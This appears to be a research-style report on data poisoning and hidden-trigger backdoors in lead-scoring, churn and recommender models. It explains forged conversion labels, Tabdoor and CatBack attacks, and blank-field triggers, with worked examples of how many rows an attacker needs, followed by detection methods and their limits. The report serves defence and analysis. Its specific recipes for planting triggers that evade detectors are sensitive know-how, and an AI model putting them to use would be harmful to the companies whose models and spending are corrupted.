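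Many companies also send their outcome labels to the platforms where they advertise. Google's Smart Bidding system automatically sets an advertiser's bid in the auction for each ad space. According to Google's *Lead Gen Playbook*, the system combines the advertiser's offline conversion data (outcomes recorded away from the website) with live information about the user's interests and intent. Google's *About qualified leads and converted leads* explains that advertisers use this data to define which leads are promising, and that the results help drive both Smart Bidding and Performance Max, Google's automated advertising campaigns. If the labels are wrong, the company pays to attract more people, or bots, like those that were mislabeled.

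An advertiser can give the bidding system a target cost per outcome. In simplified form, the most the system should bid for a click is the target cost multiplied by the probability that the click leads to the outcome. Google's real calculation uses many more signals, but an example with invented numbers can show the problem.

| Traffic | Clicks that lead to a form | Highest bid at $50 per form | Clicks that lead to a paid invoice | Highest bid at $500 per invoice |
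|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visitors | 4% | $2 | 0.4% | $2 |
| Bots that fill in forms | 20% | $10 | 0% | $0 |

If the system counted forms as the outcome, it would pay five times as much for a bot's click as for a person's, but if it counted paid invoices, it would stop buying the bots' clicks once it had enough data. Search Engine Land's *Why Performance Max for lead generation often fails* describes the first case, based on a practitioner's experience with clients' campaigns. Bots fill in the form, Google counts a good lead, and the campaign targets more of the same traffic, which the article calls a "feedback loop of doom". The article does not report how much bad traffic the campaigns bought.

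Google's *Performance Max best practices for lead generation* recommends that advertisers choose the goal closest to a sale that still occurs often enough, which Google's *Best practices for generating high-quality leads* defines as at least 15 times in the last 30 days. According to the latter page, goals such as "qualified lead" and "converted lead" automatically turn on protections against invalid traffic. These protections may stop some bots, but they cannot correct a false outcome that the advertiser's own staff have accepted and uploaded. The protected goals also include "book appointment" and "request quote", which a visitor may be able to complete without involving the advertiser's staff.

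A small advertiser may be unable to follow the advice about late outcomes. If 1% of its 1,000 monthly leads pay, it has ten payments a month, fewer than Google's 15. Blobr's *What bidding strategy is best for lead generation?*, a software vendor's guide, also says that Google rejects outcomes uploaded more than 90 days after the click, or 63 days under a newer method. A company whose sales take six months could therefore never report a payment. Contrary to Google's advice, another Search Engine Land article recommends supplying signals such as scrolling and button clicks alongside leads verified in the CRM. Scrolling and clicks are among the easiest signals for a bot to produce.

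Lead scores can enter the same system directly. In an older version of its guidance, Google suggested that more advanced advertisers import a value for each lead that represents its likelihood to convert. Suppose the 40 fakes in the opening example came through an advertisement instead of a supplier, and a sale is worth $1,000. Before the fakes, the company would value a lead from that advertisement at 5% of $1,000, or $50. Afterwards, the score would be 13.6% and the value $136, so the system could bid 2.7 times as much for similar clicks before any of the new leads had bought anything. Those clicks would produce more leads of the same kind, and the company would score them with the same poisoned model.

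### Label-flipping on customer data

Researchers have published little on forged outcomes in lead scoring, but one experiment tested closely related churn models, which predict which customers will leave. Companies train both kinds of model on past customers or leads with a yes-or-no outcome. *Experimental Study on the Robustness of Marketing Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Shrivastava, 2024), a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, used an artificial data set of 7,043 telephone and internet customers, 27% of whom had left. Shrivastava reversed a random 1%, 3% or 5% of the labels, so that some customers who had left appeared to have stayed and vice versa. In the table, recall is the share of departing customers that the model identifies.

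| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 1% flipped | Accuracy, 3% flipped | Accuracy, 5% flipped | Recall, clean | Recall, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81.4% | 78.8% | 78.4% | 76.6% | 58.8% | 47.6% |
| Support vector machine | 81.1% | 81.1% | 78.2% | 76.8% | 53.8% | 43.0% |
| Gradient boosting | 81.7% | 80.8% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 50.5% | 61.2% |
| Random forest | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 54.8% | 48.1% |
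| Neural network | 79.2% | 77.8% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 45.4% | 44.2% |

Shrivastava concludes in her thesis that models deteriorate noticeably with only 1% of labels flipped, but she may not have measured poisoning. She writes that she retrained the models on the poisoned data, but according to her list of steps, she trained them on clean data and tested them on customers with flipped labels. If she followed those steps, the flipped labels changed only the answers used to evaluate the models.

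If someone flips a share $\epsilon$ of the test labels at random, the measured accuracy of a model with accuracy $a$ falls by about $\epsilon(2a - 1)$. When $\epsilon$ is 5%, that is roughly three percentage points for each model, while the thesis reports falls of 3.1 to 5.2 points. Flipped test labels alone could therefore explain from three fifths to nearly all of the fall, depending on the model.

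Flipped test labels can't explain all the results. Flipping 1% of them can lower accuracy by at most one point, but logistic regression lost 2.6 points. Shrivastava may have retrained the models after all, or divided the customers differently in each run. Gradient boosting's recall rose to 61.2%, although flipped test labels alone would have lowered it to about 45%. The support vector machine had exactly the same results with 1% of labels flipped as with none, on all four measures in the thesis, which may be a copying error.

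Shrivastava also tried adding examples with flipped labels to the training data as a defence. The random forest then reached 92.7% accuracy on clean data, 12 points more than before any attack. A gain that large may mean that some test customers were also in the training data. For the test with 5% of labels flipped, the thesis reports a precision of 91% (the share of warnings that were right) and a recall of 95% for the same model. These imply an F1 score, which combines the two, of about 93%, but the thesis reports 56.9%.

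Even a flawless version of this experiment would say little about fraudulent leads, because random flips are a mild form of poisoning. Suppose a customer's true probability of leaving is $p$ and someone flips a share $\epsilon$ of all training labels at random. With enough data, the model learns

$$p' = (1-\epsilon)p + \epsilon(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\epsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If 5% of labels are flipped at random, a probability of 80% becomes 77% and one of 10% becomes 14%. Every estimate moves towards 50%, but the order stays the same, so a sales team working down the ranked list would still call the same people first.

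A dishonest supplier's forged labels are all acceptances, and they all fall in one group of leads. If the company in the opening example has 10,000 leads, the 40 fakes are 0.4% of the records, less than half the lowest rate in the thesis. Flipping 0.4% of all labels at random would change about two of that supplier's outcomes, while the 40 fakes triple its odds of acceptance.

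## Hidden triggers in lead-scoring models

The supplier in the previous section got higher scores by attaching forged outcomes to leads under its own name. Anyone comparing average scores by supplier could notice the change. A backdoor is more selective because the attacker attaches the forged outcomes to an unusual combination of field values, such as a particular job title, country and company size. The model then gives a high score only to leads that match the whole combination.

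Nobody appears to have published a test of hidden triggers on a company's real leads. The closest experiments use records of loans, hospital patients and a bank's phone campaign.

### How boosted trees learn a rare combination

Gradient boosting, the method that worked best for González-Flores and colleagues, uses small decision trees. Each tree sorts leads into groups called leaves with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the country Portugal?", and changes the score of every lead in a leaf by the same amount. The documentation for XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, gives a default limit of six questions in a row, which is more than enough to check for a combination of three values.

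The change for each leaf is

$$w = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, a lead adds $p - y$ to $G$ and $p(1-p)$ to $H$, where $p$ is the model's current estimate and $y$ is 1 if the lead converted and 0 if it didn't. The constant $\lambda$ shrinks the change, mostly in leaves with few leads. The model adds the change to the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, then converts the result back into a percentage.

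Suppose the model starts every lead at 10%, and an attacker has added 50 rows that carry the trigger and the label "converted". Each row adds −0.9 to $G$ and 0.09 to $H$. If a leaf contains only these rows, $G$ is −45 and $H$ is 4.5. With $\lambda$ = 1, $w$ is 45/5.5, or 8.18. XGBoost multiplies the change by a learning rate, which is 0.3 by default according to an older edition of the XGBoost documentation. The log-odds therefore rise by 2.45, from −2.20 to 0.26, and the score rises from 10% to about 56%. If later trees isolate the same rows, the score reaches 68% after the second tree and 86% after the fifth.

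XGBoost still has to find the combination, and it chooses splits that produce leaves with high values of $G^2/(H+\lambda)$. Suppose there are also 10,000 genuine leads, 10% of which converted. Each of the three trigger values appears in 800 of them, 64 have the first two values, and none has all three. The table follows the branch that contains the trigger rows, assuming the genuine leads in it also convert at 10%.

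| Values the tree has asked about | Genuine leads in the branch | Trigger rows | Share converted | $G^2/(H+\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 50 | 15% | 26 |
| First and second | 64 | 50 | 49% | 180 |
| All three | 0 | 50 | 100% | 368 |

The genuine leads add nothing to $G$ overall, because 10% is already the right score for them, but they add to $H$. Each question that removes genuine leads therefore makes the branch look better. Even the first value in the combination helps slightly, so the tree can find the combination one value at a time. Stronger genuine patterns may use up the questions in the first few trees, but later trees correct the remaining errors, and the 50 trigger rows still have large errors in the same direction until a leaf separates them.

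A basic logistic regression is harder to backdoor with this trigger because it gives each value its own weight. To score the combination at 90%, it would have to raise the scores of leads with only one of the values from 10% to about 32%, and training would penalise those errors on hundreds of genuine leads. Boosted trees can learn combinations without raising those other scores, which makes them useful but also easy to backdoor.

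*Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) directly tests hidden triggers in boosted trees. The researchers added trigger rows to a clean model without retraining it from scratch, and the attack success rate rose from a low level to 100%. When they removed the rows' influence, the rate fell back to the clean model's level.

### What a minimum leaf weight costs

XGBoost can prevent very small leaves with a setting that rejects any leaf whose $H$ is below a minimum, which is 1 by default. At a starting score of 10%, twelve trigger rows are enough to reach that minimum, and one tree that isolates them would raise their score to about 35%. At a starting score of 1.5%, the order rate of Zhang's carmaker, an attacker would need 68 rows to reach it.

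If the company raises the minimum $H$ to 5, the first tree can't create the 50-row leaf, because its $H$ is only 4.5. But the attacker could get around this by adding six more rows. Even without the extra rows, the first tree could put the 50 trigger rows in a leaf with 50 ordinary leads, which would raise the score of the whole leaf to about 30%. Each row would then add 0.21 to $H$ instead of 0.09, so the 50 trigger rows would have an $H$ of 10.5 and the next tree could isolate them.

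A minimum of 13 would work at any score, because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25 and the $H$ of 50 rows is therefore never more than 12.5. But it would also stop the model from isolating any genuine group of up to 51 leads. Suppose 40 hospitals asked for a quote and 24 of them bought. With the default minimum, the model could learn to score such leads near 60%. With a minimum of 13, the hospitals have to share a leaf with other leads. If they share it with 160 ordinary leads that convert at 10%, the average is 20%, and the sales team may call the next hospital too late. The setting affects forged groups and profitable new markets alike because both are small groups with unusually good outcomes.

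### Common values in a rare combination

In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023), Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues tested several triggers on tables of loans, forest types, particle collisions and astronomical objects. They mainly attacked transformers, a type of neural network, but also tried XGBoost. Later work calls their attack Tabdoor.

The first kind of trigger sets a field to a value 10% beyond its normal range, so a lead might appear to come from a company larger than any other in the database. A model learns this easily, but anyone who looks for extreme values can find it. The second kind is harder to notice because each value looks normal in its own column. The attacker sets the three most important fields to their most common values, after checking that no clean row has all three.

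This second recipe would need adjusting for a lead form, because the most common options in three drop-down menus probably occur together, while even the most common values in a table of precise measurements may never do so. If 30% of leads choose the most common option in each menu, and the choices are independent, 270 of 10,000 leads have all three, so an attacker would have to pick less popular options.

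On XGBoost, almost every version of the attack reached 100% success with a small share of rows poisoned. One exception was the extreme-value trigger on the particle data, which reached 96% with 1% of rows poisoned. On the transformers, the common-value trigger needed poisoning rates of up to 3%. Its results on the particle data are weak evidence about backdoors, because Pleiter and colleagues found that a clean model given the chosen values already predicted the attacker's label in most cases.

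The choice of field matters most when the attacker can add only a few rows. Some fields needed at least twenty times as many poisoned rows as others for a single-field trigger to succeed. Fields whose values mostly fall in a narrow range tended to work better than fields with evenly spread values. A field's importance to the model did not consistently predict how well it worked as a trigger.

Pleiter and colleagues also tested a clean-label version, adding a single-field trigger only to rows that already had the outcome they wanted. On the loan data, this version needed about twice the poisoning rate. On the forest data with TabNet, a neural network for tables, it needed 121 rows instead of 37. It often failed with SAINT, a transformer, on the forest and astronomical data. XGBoost behaved much like SAINT on the forest data, where success grew slowly, to 83% in the one result Pleiter and colleagues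 quote.

The clean-label version matters for lead scoring because a supplier might use it without forging any outcomes. The supplier could put an unusual combination of values into leads it expects will buy, wait for the company to retrain, and then put the same combination into poor leads. The attack would be less reliable than in the experiment, where the researchers knew every outcome in advance. If 40% of the marked leads buy, boosted trees will push the trigger's score towards 40% instead of 100%, though 40% is still four times the average in the earlier example.

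### CatBack and the bank's phone campaign

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) reports the experiment closest to lead scoring. One of its five data sets, Bank Marketing, records whether clients bought a deposit after a bank phoned them. OpenML (2022) traces the data to a 2011 paper by Moro, Laureano and Cortez on direct marketing. The version used in the experiment has 11,162 rows, each with six numerical fields and nine categorical ones, such as job and marital status.

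Earlier attacks on tables mostly changed numbers, because an attacker can't adjust a category in small steps. CatBack first turns every category into a number:

$$r = \frac{c_{\max} - c}{c_{\max} - 1}$$

Here $c$ is the number of rows with the category and $c_{\max}$ is the number with the most common one. If 50 clients are managers, 30 are technicians and 20 are retired, the three jobs become 0, 0.41 and 0.61. Small offsets separate categories with equal counts. The attack then has four steps:

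1. The attacker trains a model on the converted table.
2. They search for one set of changes, $\delta$, that pushes rows towards the attacker's label when added to them. A penalty keeps the altered rows close to the most common values.
3. They add $\delta$ to a random share of the rows, cut off values outside the normal range, round each category to a real one, and give these rows the attacker's label.
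4. They convert the table back to its original form, and the victim trains on it.

So the trigger is a shift that can produce different values in different rows, unlike Tabdoor's fixed combination. Step 2 needs gradients, which XGBoost does not provide, so Tajalli and colleagues calculated the shift on TabNet and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned table. The table below shows the results on Bank Marketing. Without poisoning, XGBoost was 85.3% accurate with the same standard encoding of categories.

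| Poisoning rate, in rows | Success when the attacker wants "no deposit" | Success when the attacker wants "deposit" | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 84.7–84.9% |
| 2% | 95.4% | 97.3% | 84.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 99.2% | 84.7–85.0% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 99.96% | 84.6% |

At the 1% poisoning rate, accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, which a company could easily mistake for normal variation. Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned table to AutoML, Google's service for training models automatically. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 97.0% of rows with the trigger, and the service gave no warning. They attacked their own model rather than a real customer's, but the test showed that the service's automatic data processing didn't stop the backdoor.

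CatBack compares less favorably with older attacks. BadNets, originally designed for images, gives a few fields fixed random values within their normal range. Tajalli and colleagues say its trigger covers 0.08% of the fields, but their calculation (64 of 784 pixels) gives 8%, or about one of Bank Marketing's 15 fields. The next table shows success rates at a 2% poisoning rate when the attacker wants the model to predict "deposit". FT-Transformer, like SAINT, is a transformer for tabular data.

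| Attack | XGBoost | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| Tabdoor | 99.3% | 28.8% | 78.1% | 24.2% |
| CatBack | 97.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 88.2% |

CatBack did better than the simpler attacks on the neural networks, but on XGBoost, the model most relevant to lead scoring, both simpler attacks did slightly better. BadNets also reached almost 100% on XGBoost with census data, where Tabdoor reached only 19%. An attacker may therefore need neither an optimised shift nor access to a neural network. One exact number that few genuine rows share may be enough, because a tree can isolate it with two splits, such as "balance above 3,400" and "balance below 3,420".

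### What the success rates include

A success rate of 95% probably means that the trigger changed the answer for fewer than 95% of clients, because the test appears to include clients who already had the attacker's label. The XGBoost percentages in the first CatBack table all match counts out of 2,233, which is a fifth of the data set. On that count, 99.96% would be a single failure. If the test had included only the clients who didn't buy, about 1,180 in a fifth of the data, a single failure would have given 99.92%.

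About 47% of the clients bought a deposit, so with "deposit" as the attacker's label, a trigger that did nothing would have a success rate of roughly 47%. At the 1% rate, there were about 107 failures. Even if all of them were clients who hadn't bought, the trigger worked on 91% of that group. The same calculation for "no deposit" gives 86%. Both figures are lower limits, so the backdoor is strong with either label.

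The correction matters more when the attacker has less data. Tajalli and colleagues repeated the attack but gave the attacker only 10% of the data set, and success on XGBoost fell to 82.7%. If they counted the same way, the trigger may have worked on as few as 67% of the clients who hadn't bought. TabNet's rate was 52.4%, barely better than no trigger. On the three largest data sets, where 10% is tens of thousands of rows or more, XGBoost's success rate stayed above 99%. The number of rows the attacker can study seems to matter more than the percentage.

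Tajalli and colleagues also give no baseline success rate for the shift on an unpoisoned model. They designed the shift to change TabNet's predictions before any poisoning, so it may also change some of a clean XGBoost model's predictions. Those cases would be evasion, which needs no backdoor. However, the success rate increases from 95.2% to 99.96% as the poisoning rate rises, which suggests that the poisoned rows do contribute.

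The original results also contain a figure that looks like a misprint. The paper gives a success rate of "10.00" for SAINT on Bank Marketing at a 1% rate, with "deposit" as the attacker's label. The success rates at 2%, 5% and 10% are all 100%, and the success rate for the opposite label at 1% is 96.3%. Also, no share of 2,233 rows rounds to 10.00%, since 223 rows would give 9.99% and 224 would give 10.03%. The intended figure was almost certainly 100.0.

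### Which fields a lead can set

In the experiments, the attacker can change any field in the data, but a person who fills in a form controls far fewer. The table sorts typical lead fields by who sets them, though the details depend on each company's software.

| Field | Who or what sets it | Can an outsider choose the value? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, job title, message | The person filling in the form | Yes |
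| Country, industry or company size from a menu | The person filling in the form | Yes, unless the company replaces the answer with purchased data |
| Optional fields left blank | The person filling in the form | Yes |
| Source or campaign | A tracking link or a supplier's upload | Often |
| Pages visited, emails clicked, time of submission | The company's software | Indirectly, through real or automated visits |
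| Revenue or headcount from a data vendor | The vendor | Only by misleading the vendor |
| Past purchases and payments | The company's accounts | Only by buying something |
| Lead status, number of calls, call notes | Sales staff | No |

In the Bank Marketing dataset, a client could give a false job or level of education, but the account balance comes from the bank's records, and the bank's staff determine the number of calls and the month of the last one. CatBack's shift can change any of these fields. Its penalty measures how far an altered row is from the most common values, so it does not guarantee that the trigger leaves most fields unchanged. If the shift changes the balance or the number of calls, only someone who can edit the bank's database could use the trigger at will.

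The results for BadNets and for single-field triggers suggest that an attacker could build a trigger from form fields alone. Three menus with ten options each allow 1,000 combinations. In a database of 10,000 leads, each combination will average ten leads, and some will have none. An outsider cannot see which combinations are unused, so the safest guess is one that makes little sense, such as a hospital doctor at a small construction firm. But a salesperson who reads the record may find it odd and disqualify the lead.

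A field where people type a number would be more convenient for an attacker. An outsider could enter "1,437 employees" every time, which looks ordinary but is a value few genuine leads share. The trigger fails if the company groups the answers into ranges before training or replaces them with a vendor's figure. It also works only if the field reaches the model in the same form during training and scoring.

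The attacker in CatBack's main experiment has the full training set and sets the labels, which is the kind of access an employee or outside trainer would have.

### Blank fields as a trigger

Many people skip the optional fields on a form, so the pattern of blanks could be a trigger. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this on hospital records in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*. They attacked models that use 17 measurements over the first 48 hours to predict whether an intensive-care patient will die. Each patient has 816 cells, one per measurement per hour, and on average 57% are empty because staff can't record everything.

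Hospitals and researchers usually fill empty cells before training, for example with the previous measurement. They may also keep a second table, called a mask, that marks which cells were originally empty. The mask helps because a missing test can be a clue about the patient. In the attack, Joe and colleagues gave a small share of the training records one chosen pattern of blanks and reversed their labels. They used a neural network to generate realistic patterns, since a random one would look out of place.

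The simplest model they tested, a linear one, gave the attacker's label to 98% of records with the pattern when only 0.4% of the training records carried it. Their earlier attack, which made small changes to the measurements themselves, needed 3% for the same result. Simple models have trouble with combinations, as noted earlier, but a pattern of 816 cells lets a linear model add up many small weights, while three form fields give it only three.

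Joe and colleagues also tried to limit the trigger to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. At first the pattern affected lighter patients too. The effect became more selective after they added records of lighter patients with the same pattern and correct labels. A supplier could in principle use a similar method to limit a trigger to leads from one industry.

The attack works poorly if the model's input does not show which cells were empty. The input to lead-scoring models may well show this. Tajalli and colleagues note that boosted trees handle missing values naturally, and XGBoost does so by learning which branch a blank should follow. However, Joe and colleagues did not test boosted trees, so their success rates can't be applied directly to these models.

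A form also has far fewer cells than a hospital record. Eight optional fields give 256 patterns of blanks. If people filled in each field half the time, independently of the others, each pattern would appear in about 39 of 10,000 leads. If an attacker added 50 fake conversions with one of these patterns, and 10% of genuine leads converted, about 61% of the leads with that pattern would be recorded as converted. The attacker could do better with a pattern that real people avoid, such as a fax number but no company name. If the company buys data to fill the gaps and keeps no record of which fields were blank, the pattern disappears before training.

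### From the bank's table to a company's leads

The Bank Marketing data set is small, but many companies have even fewer closed leads. If the training set was four fifths of the bank's data, a 1% poisoning rate is about 89 rows. For a company with 600 past leads, 1% is six rows, which is too few for XGBoost to isolate in its first tree at the default setting and a 10% starting score. A poisoning rate that worked on the bank's data is therefore a poor guide to what would work on a smaller data set, and the number of trigger rows is a better one.

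The data sets also differ in how common the positive outcome is. Nearly half of the bank's clients in this data set bought a deposit, while only 1.5% of the carmaker's leads led to an order. Tajalli and colleagues also attacked a set of credit-card transactions of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. When they poisoned 1% of the rows, using "fraud" as the attacker's label, XGBoost gave that label to 99.9% of rows with the trigger, so the rarity of fraud did not protect the model. It would make the attack much easier to notice, though, because the forged fraud cases outnumbered the genuine ones by about five to one. At the carmaker's order rate, 10,000 leads produce 150 orders, and a 1% poisoning rate would add 100 false ones. The finance department would probably notice that no money had come in for them.

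When sales are rare, an attack can also succeed without changing the predicted label. A sales team usually works down a ranked list, so a trigger that raises a lead's score from 1.5% to 30% could put it at the top even though the predicted label is still "no sale". These experiments check only whether the model outputs the attacker's label, so they would count this attack as a failure.

Retraining may weaken a trigger, but the evidence is mixed. To imitate a change in the population, Tajalli and colleagues changed the values in a quarter of the columns for all test rows and a quarter of the training rows. After retraining, CatBack's success against TabNet fell to 19% on the census data and 24% on the forest data, but against SAINT it stayed at 99% and 92%. They did not report this test for XGBoost. A retrained lead-scoring model would keep learning from the trigger rows while they stayed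 in the training window, which can be up to two years in Dynamics 365.

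## Detecting poisoned records and hidden triggers

A company that suspects poisoning can search its records for outliers, its account network for coordinated behaviour, or the trained model for a trigger. The table lists five well-known methods. P-Scanner, which checks item titles for text that doesn't belong, is a specialised form of record search.

| Method | What it examines | What the defender needs | Applies directly to boosted trees? |
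|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | The values in each record | The training table | Yes, since it checks the table before training |
| Label propagation | Links between accounts and items | The interaction log and a few suspected fakes | Yes, if the records form a network |
| Spectral Signatures | A neural network's internal numbers for each record | The training records and the network | No |
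| Neural Cleanse | How a network's answer responds to changes in the input | The network and some ordinary inputs | No |
| Fine-pruning | The activity of individual neurons | The network and some clean records | No |

The last three methods need a network's neurons or gradients. Boosted trees have no neurons, and they have no gradients because their scores jump when a value crosses a split.

### Records that stand out

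Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed finding unusual records by how easy they are to separate from the rest. The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of rows.
2. Pick a random column and a random value in its range, and split the sample there.
3. Keep splitting each part until every row is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.
4. Build many such trees and average the number of splits each row needed.

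Lecture notes from the University of Bucharest reproduce an example in which an ordinary point takes 12 splits to isolate and an outlier takes 4. The usual score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

where $\bar h(x)$ is the row's average number of splits and $c(n)$ is the average expected for a sample of $n$ rows. For 256 rows, $c(n)$ is about 10.2, so an average of 4 splits gives a score of 0.76 and an average of 12 gives 0.44. The company then investigates the rows with the highest scores.

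Tajalli and colleagues ran Isolation Forest on the Adult census data after poisoning 2% of the rows with CatBack, their attack on tabular data. It flagged 520 of the 26,048 rows, the same number that had been poisoned, but none of the flagged rows were poisoned. Picking 520 rows at random would have found about ten. On the forest-cover data, Isolation Forest missed all 9,296 poisoned rows, where random picks would have found about 186. The poisoned rows were apparently more ordinary than the genuine ones, which fits CatBack's penalty for departing from the most common values.

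They also tried DBSCAN, which groups rows that lie close together and flags the rest. On the census data, it flagged 94 of the 520 poisoned rows but also 14,204 genuine ones, more than half the total. It did a little better on the forest-cover data, flagging 23% of the poisoned rows and 14% of the genuine ones.

Standard Isolation Forest also ignores the outcome label. If 50 leads share a combination of job, country and company size, and all 50 converted, the suspicious part is the link between the combination and the outcome. A search that includes outcomes could find that link, but it would also flag genuine groups such as the hospitals in the earlier example.

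### Accounts that act together

A fake account can look ordinary on its own and still resemble nineteen others. Label propagation looks for such groups by spreading suspicion through a network:

1. The shop links each account to the items it bought.
2. It gives a score of 1 to accounts it already suspects and 0 to all others.
3. Each item takes the average score of its buyers, and each account then takes the average score of its items.
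4. The shop mixes the new scores with the starting ones, so that suspicion fades with distance, and repeats step 3 until the scores settle.

Suppose the camping shop has confirmed that five of the water-filter maker's twenty accounts are fake. The filter has 45 buyers, so its first score is 5/45, or 0.11. The tent has 420 buyers, so its first score is 5/420, or 0.01. The fifteen undiscovered fake accounts bought only these two items, so each gets their average score, 0.06. A real customer who bought the filter and nine unconnected products gets about 0.01, but one who bought only the filter gets 0.11 and looks more suspicious than the undiscovered fakes.

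Mao and colleagues tested a detector of this type, "Catch the Black Sheep", against their own IndirectAD attack. They measured its performance by AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake account a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

The highest AUC for Catch the Black Sheep was 0.22, so it ranked fake accounts below real ones in at least 78% of pairs. The ranking still held information, since reversing it would give an AUC of at least 0.78. However, a company could not safely reverse it without knowing in advance that the attack inverts the ranking. Reversing it would also hide any fakes that the detector ranks correctly.

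Mao and colleagues also built a simpler detector for the pattern that IndirectAD leaves. It counts how often each pair of items appears together across all users, then scores each account by the average count for its pairs. Using it does not require knowing which two items the attacker linked. The table shows its AUC on the Amazon Books data when every IndirectAD profile contained both the bridge item and the target.

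| Fake accounts | Direct injection | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from few fake accounts. By a standard approximation, the margin of error is roughly ±0.18 for ten accounts and ±0.26 for five. With ten accounts, the detector probably did better than guessing against IndirectAD, but its advantage over direct injection could be due to chance. The AUC was also 0.72 when only half of the fake profiles contained both items, so the detector may have responded mainly to something other than the linked pair.

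An AUC of 0.72 is also less useful than it sounds, because on average 28% of real users scored higher than a given fake account. In a data set of 21,965 users, an investigator working down the list from the highest score would go through about 6,100 real users before reaching a typical fake.

Mao and colleagues suggest watching for sudden changes in how often two items appear together, especially when one of them is unpopular. One measure is lift, the number of people who bought both items divided by the number expected if the purchases were unrelated. In the camping shop, 400 of 40,000 customers bought the tent and 25 bought the filter, so the expected number of joint buyers is 0.25. One customer bought both, which gives a lift of 4. Adding the twenty fake accounts raises the lift to about 44. The lantern's lift of 24 is also high, but it built up through real purchases, so a sudden jump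 is better evidence of poisoning than a high lift. A television programme about water filters could cause a similar jump.

Older detectors apply standard classifiers to hand-designed features of each profile, while newer ones use neural networks to analyze the order of a user's actions or the whole network of accounts. The newer detectors are not necessarily better against new attacks. In the 2026 AlignPoison experiments, for example, the established detector did no better than chance.

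### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector has trouble when fake accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 are fake, and its detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real customers. It would flag 400 fakes and 9,995 real customers, so only about 4% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 500 | 400 |
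| Real | 999,500 | 9,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,395 |

Only 400 of the 10,395 flags are right, or 3.8%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of accounts that are fake, $t$ the share of fakes caught and $f$ the share of real accounts flagged, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the flags to be right, the platform would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.04%. The same detector would do better on the lead table from the earlier section, where 40 of about 10,000 leads were fake. It would catch 32 of the fake leads and flag about 100 genuine ones, so 24% of its flags would be right.

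A second source of evidence can make flags much more reliable. If another detector were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, both detectors would flag the same 320 of the platform's 500 fakes and only about 100 of the same real customers, so about 76% of the accounts flagged by both would be fake. But real detectors often make the same mistakes, since both may flag a customer with odd tastes.

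The harm from the false alarms depends on what the platform does with flagged accounts. Closing 9,995 real accounts would be a serious mistake, but leaving them out of the next training run would remove only 1% of the genuine data. The excluded accounts may mostly belong to customers who buy unusual products, and the recommender would get worse for them first.

### Traces inside a neural network

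Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for poison in what a network has learned from the records. A trigger strongly predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it. Two records that look similar in the raw data can therefore be far apart in the network's later layers. The method works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
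2. For each label, collect the network's internal numbers for every record with that label. These form a list $R(x_i)$ for record $x_i$.
3. Subtract the average list, $\bar R$, and find the direction $v$ in which the remaining lists vary most.
4. Score each record by how far it lies along that direction, $\tau_i = ((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v)^2$.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores and train a new network from scratch.

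The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from each label.

Tran and colleagues prove that the poison is separable if its average is far enough from the clean average:

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the averages of the clean and poisoned lists, $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label's records. Poisoned records are harder to separate when they are rare. If 10% of the records are poisoned, the guarantee holds when the averages are at least 7.7$\sigma$ apart. At 1%, they must be at least 24.5$\sigma$ apart. The method may still succeed at shorter distances.

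Spectral Signatures tested its method on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. One test added 500 pictures of planes that contained a trigger and were labeled "bird". The trigger then worked on 89.8% of test images. The method removed all but seven of the poisoned pictures, and after retraining the trigger's success rate was 1.5%, close to the 1.2% of a clean network. The method did not work on the raw pictures, which supports the idea that the network has to amplify the trigger first.

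Genuine customers who convert are a varied group, so Tran and colleagues ran a relevant test when they merged cats and dogs into a single label, "pets". The method left at most six poisoned pictures in any version of that test.

Removing records does more harm when there are few of them. In the plane test, the recipe discarded 7,500 pictures across the ten labels, at least 7,000 of them genuine, and accuracy did not suffer. In a set of 10,000 leads with 150 real orders and 100 forged ones, the recipe would remove 150 of the 250 positive records. Even if it caught every forgery, it would also delete 50 real orders, a third of the company's successful sales.

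Tajalli and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures against the CatBack attack and gave the method the true poisoning rate, which a real company would not know. In the setting they considered least favourable to the attacker, the method mostly exposed the attack on the Bank Marketing data, the dataset closest to lead scoring. But it failed in more than three quarters of cases overall in that setting, and did worse in others. It also often scored genuine records with other labels as highly as the poisoned ones, so cleaning the data reduced ordinary accuracy.

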